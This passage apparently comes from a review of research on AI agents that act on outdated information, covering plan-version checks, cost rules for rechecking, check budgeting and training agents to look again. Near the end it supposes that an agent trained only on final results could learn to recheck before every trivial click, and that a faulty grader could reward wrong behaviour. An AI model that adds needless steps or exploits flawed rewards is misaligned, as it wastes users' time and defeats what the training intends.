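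An agent can also refresh a fact and leave a plan built on it unchanged. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which one agent plans a shipment and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement but ships the order anyway, because the latest plan was based on the old requirement. The agent carrying out the plan made this kind of mistake 15 times in 30 trial runs with no check.

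The proposed remedy, PlanFence, stores each plan with the versions of the facts it was based on. Before an important action, the harness compares those versions with the current ones. If any differ, the agent gets one chance to make a new plan, and the harness checks again before letting it act.

In a further test, five Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agents shared each task, and a requirement changed after planning. With PlanFence, the agents completed all 30 tasks. They completed none when the requirement was refreshed only after the agent had chosen its action. They also completed none when it was refreshed before the choice. In that case the agent chose the right action in 28 tasks, but a later agent, still working from old information, undid the correct work.

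These results support parts of both views. Models can often adapt when they receive the new fact in time, but they don't reliably trace its consequences through earlier work. The harness can trace them only if it has a record of what the plan depended on. Chen and colleagues showed this using the check from S-Bus, Khan's server for shared records. The check detected none of 30 changes when it had only the second agent's reading history, and all 30 when it also had the versions that the inherited plan was based on. PlanFence gets these versions from application code, so it can't check a dependency that the developers fail to record.

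Notes that a coding agent keeps between sessions can go stale in the same way. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested whether models could identify outdated notes after a change to the reference against which a program's behaviours had been verified. Rechecking every behaviour that used a changed file would have covered about 88 of the 96 in each test project, but only about 17 were affected. Linking each note to the exact content behind it helped a smaller Claude model, Haiku, identify the outdated notes in all seven projects. The larger Sonnet model often got a perfect score even without the links.

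### When a check is worth its price

An agent can't check everything. Phukan and colleagues point out that whenever a check rules out one option, the agent has to check the assumptions behind its replacement too. They suggest weighing how likely a fact is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it. For a single action, this leads to a simple rule. Check again when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action has become wrong, L is the loss the check would avert if it has, and c is the price of the check.

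This example applies the rule to a click and a payment, using invented prices. Suppose that changes that invalidate the agent's reading arrive every 20 minutes on average, and that the agent acts 6.51 seconds after its reading, as in the earlier example. Then p is 0.54%. Suppose also that the user's time is worth one cent a second ($36 an hour). Asking the model to look again takes about five seconds, and the model call costs another cent, so c is 6 cents.

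| Action | Loss if it is wrong | p × L | Price of looking again | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click that opens the wrong page, which takes 10 seconds to undo | 10 cents | 0.05 cents | 6 cents | No |
| A non-refundable ticket that costs $100 more than the user's limit | $100 | 54 cents | 6 cents | Yes |

The click would need a 60% chance of being wrong to justify the second look, while the payment needs only 0.06%.

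The table overstates the value of a second look, because the price can change again while the model processes the new screenshot. The chance of that in five seconds is 0.42%, so looking again lowers the risk only from 0.54% to 0.42% and is worth about 12.5 cents instead of 54. A check in code that leaves a gap of 0.13 seconds lowers the risk to 0.01%, so it is worth about 53 cents and costs a small fraction of a cent. If the seller checks the limit as it accepts the order, that prevents the whole loss.

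False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the page changes once a minute and the harness cancels the action after any change, benign changes will stop about 10% of actions. Each cancellation costs roughly another 7.5 cents in time and model use, which averages 0.7 cents per action. That hardly matters for the payment, but it is more than ten times the expected loss from the click.

Developers will know L better than p. They can tell which tools spend money or delete data, but they have to estimate the rate of invalidating changes from logs or guess it. An average rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker. When L is high, it makes sense to run a quick, precise check every time.

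When agents share information, the harness can announce each change as it happens instead of checking before each action. Chen and colleagues compared the delays from both methods for five agents on a simulated mobile network. Checking added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the information changed. Announcing changes added 52 milliseconds when there was one change for every four actions, but 1,196 milliseconds when there were 16 changes per action. Announcing added less delay than checking up to about one change per action.

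### Budgeting checks over a long task

A long-running agent has many facts it could check and limited time. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) treats each check as an errand that takes time from the agent's main task. The agent starts with 26 pieces of information, such as which paths are open, and some later become false without any announcement. At each step, it can continue its task or run an errand.

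ERRAND keeps an estimate q of the chance that each piece of information is out of date. The estimate drifts toward a long-run average as time passes and resets when the agent sees the fact again. The value of checking is

min{q × ℓ, (1 − q) × g}

where ℓ is the loss from using the information if it is false, and g is the benefit lost by not using it if it is true. If ℓ is 100 and g is 50, the values are as follows.

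| Chance that the information is out of date | Value of checking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 33% | 33 |
| 95% | 2.5 |

Checks are most valuable when the agent could reasonably either use the information or stop using it. If the chance that the information is stale is 1%, the agent can safely use it. At 95%, the agent should stop using it, and a check is unlikely to change that. Under the simpler rule p × L, the agent would still check at 95%, because the rule assumes that it will otherwise go ahead.

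ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the information and how long the answer should remain useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. It runs the best errand only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget is tight. It also updates its estimates, without extra actions, from what the agent observes during ordinary work. This scheduling requires no model calls.

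Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND with Qwen3-8B over 2,000 steps. The last column shows success on the steps where checking could matter.

| Method | Limit on checks per 100 steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 51.1% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 12 | 61.4% |
| Checks without weighing their value | 12 | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 12 | 71.9% |

With no limit on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for them. The method that didn't weigh the value of checks used 70.7%, which left less time for the task, and it finished 4.5 points below ERRAND with a limit.

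With poorly calibrated estimates of q, ERRAND's success fell by 13.0 points, more than when Wu and colleagues removed any other part. The test also favoured the method, because it used a scripted world where each fact was separate and easy to check. When the researchers counted only steps on which the agent used its stored information, ERRAND's lead over checking without weighing value shrank from 10.0 points to 1.8. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from not using doubtful information.

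### Training agents to look again

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, tried to train a model to check again. Their benchmark has 227 tool-use tasks in which a change, such as a blocked route or a new price, upsets the agent's plan. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them. A common failure was repeating calls from the old plan without checking the state first.

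The researchers collected successful runs from similar tasks and had a language model edit them. In the edited runs, the agent worked out why something had failed, read the state again before continuing, and confirmed the result at the end. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, on these runs.

| Training | Tasks completed | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.57% | 7.6 |
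| Successful runs, unedited | 23.10% | 32.7 |
| Successful runs, edited | 25.11% | 15.3 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results as it practises, brought the final score to 27.17%. Most of the improvement came simply from training on changing tasks. Editing the runs added only two points, and because it changed three habits at once, we can't tell how much came from rereading the state. But the editing also halved the number of tool calls, so an agent that checks at the right moments may need fewer steps overall. The clearest gain was on tasks that a change had made impossible, where the agent had to recognize this and tell the user. The score on these tasks rose from 10.0% without training to 61.1% with the edited runs.

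Kadu and colleagues propose using their environments for reinforcement learning too, but they haven't yet trained a model on them. A faulty environment could reinforce the wrong behavior, for example by rewarding an agent when the planned change never happened. In one test, their grading system accepted none of 26 deliberately corrupted records, but in another test, which used externally generated records, it caught only 25 of 39.

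The reward also has to include a penalty for each check. Hui and colleagues scored most tasks by their final state, so how often their agent checked had no direct effect on its reward for those tasks. An agent trained only on final results could learn to reread the page before every click, even clicks that take only ten seconds to undo.
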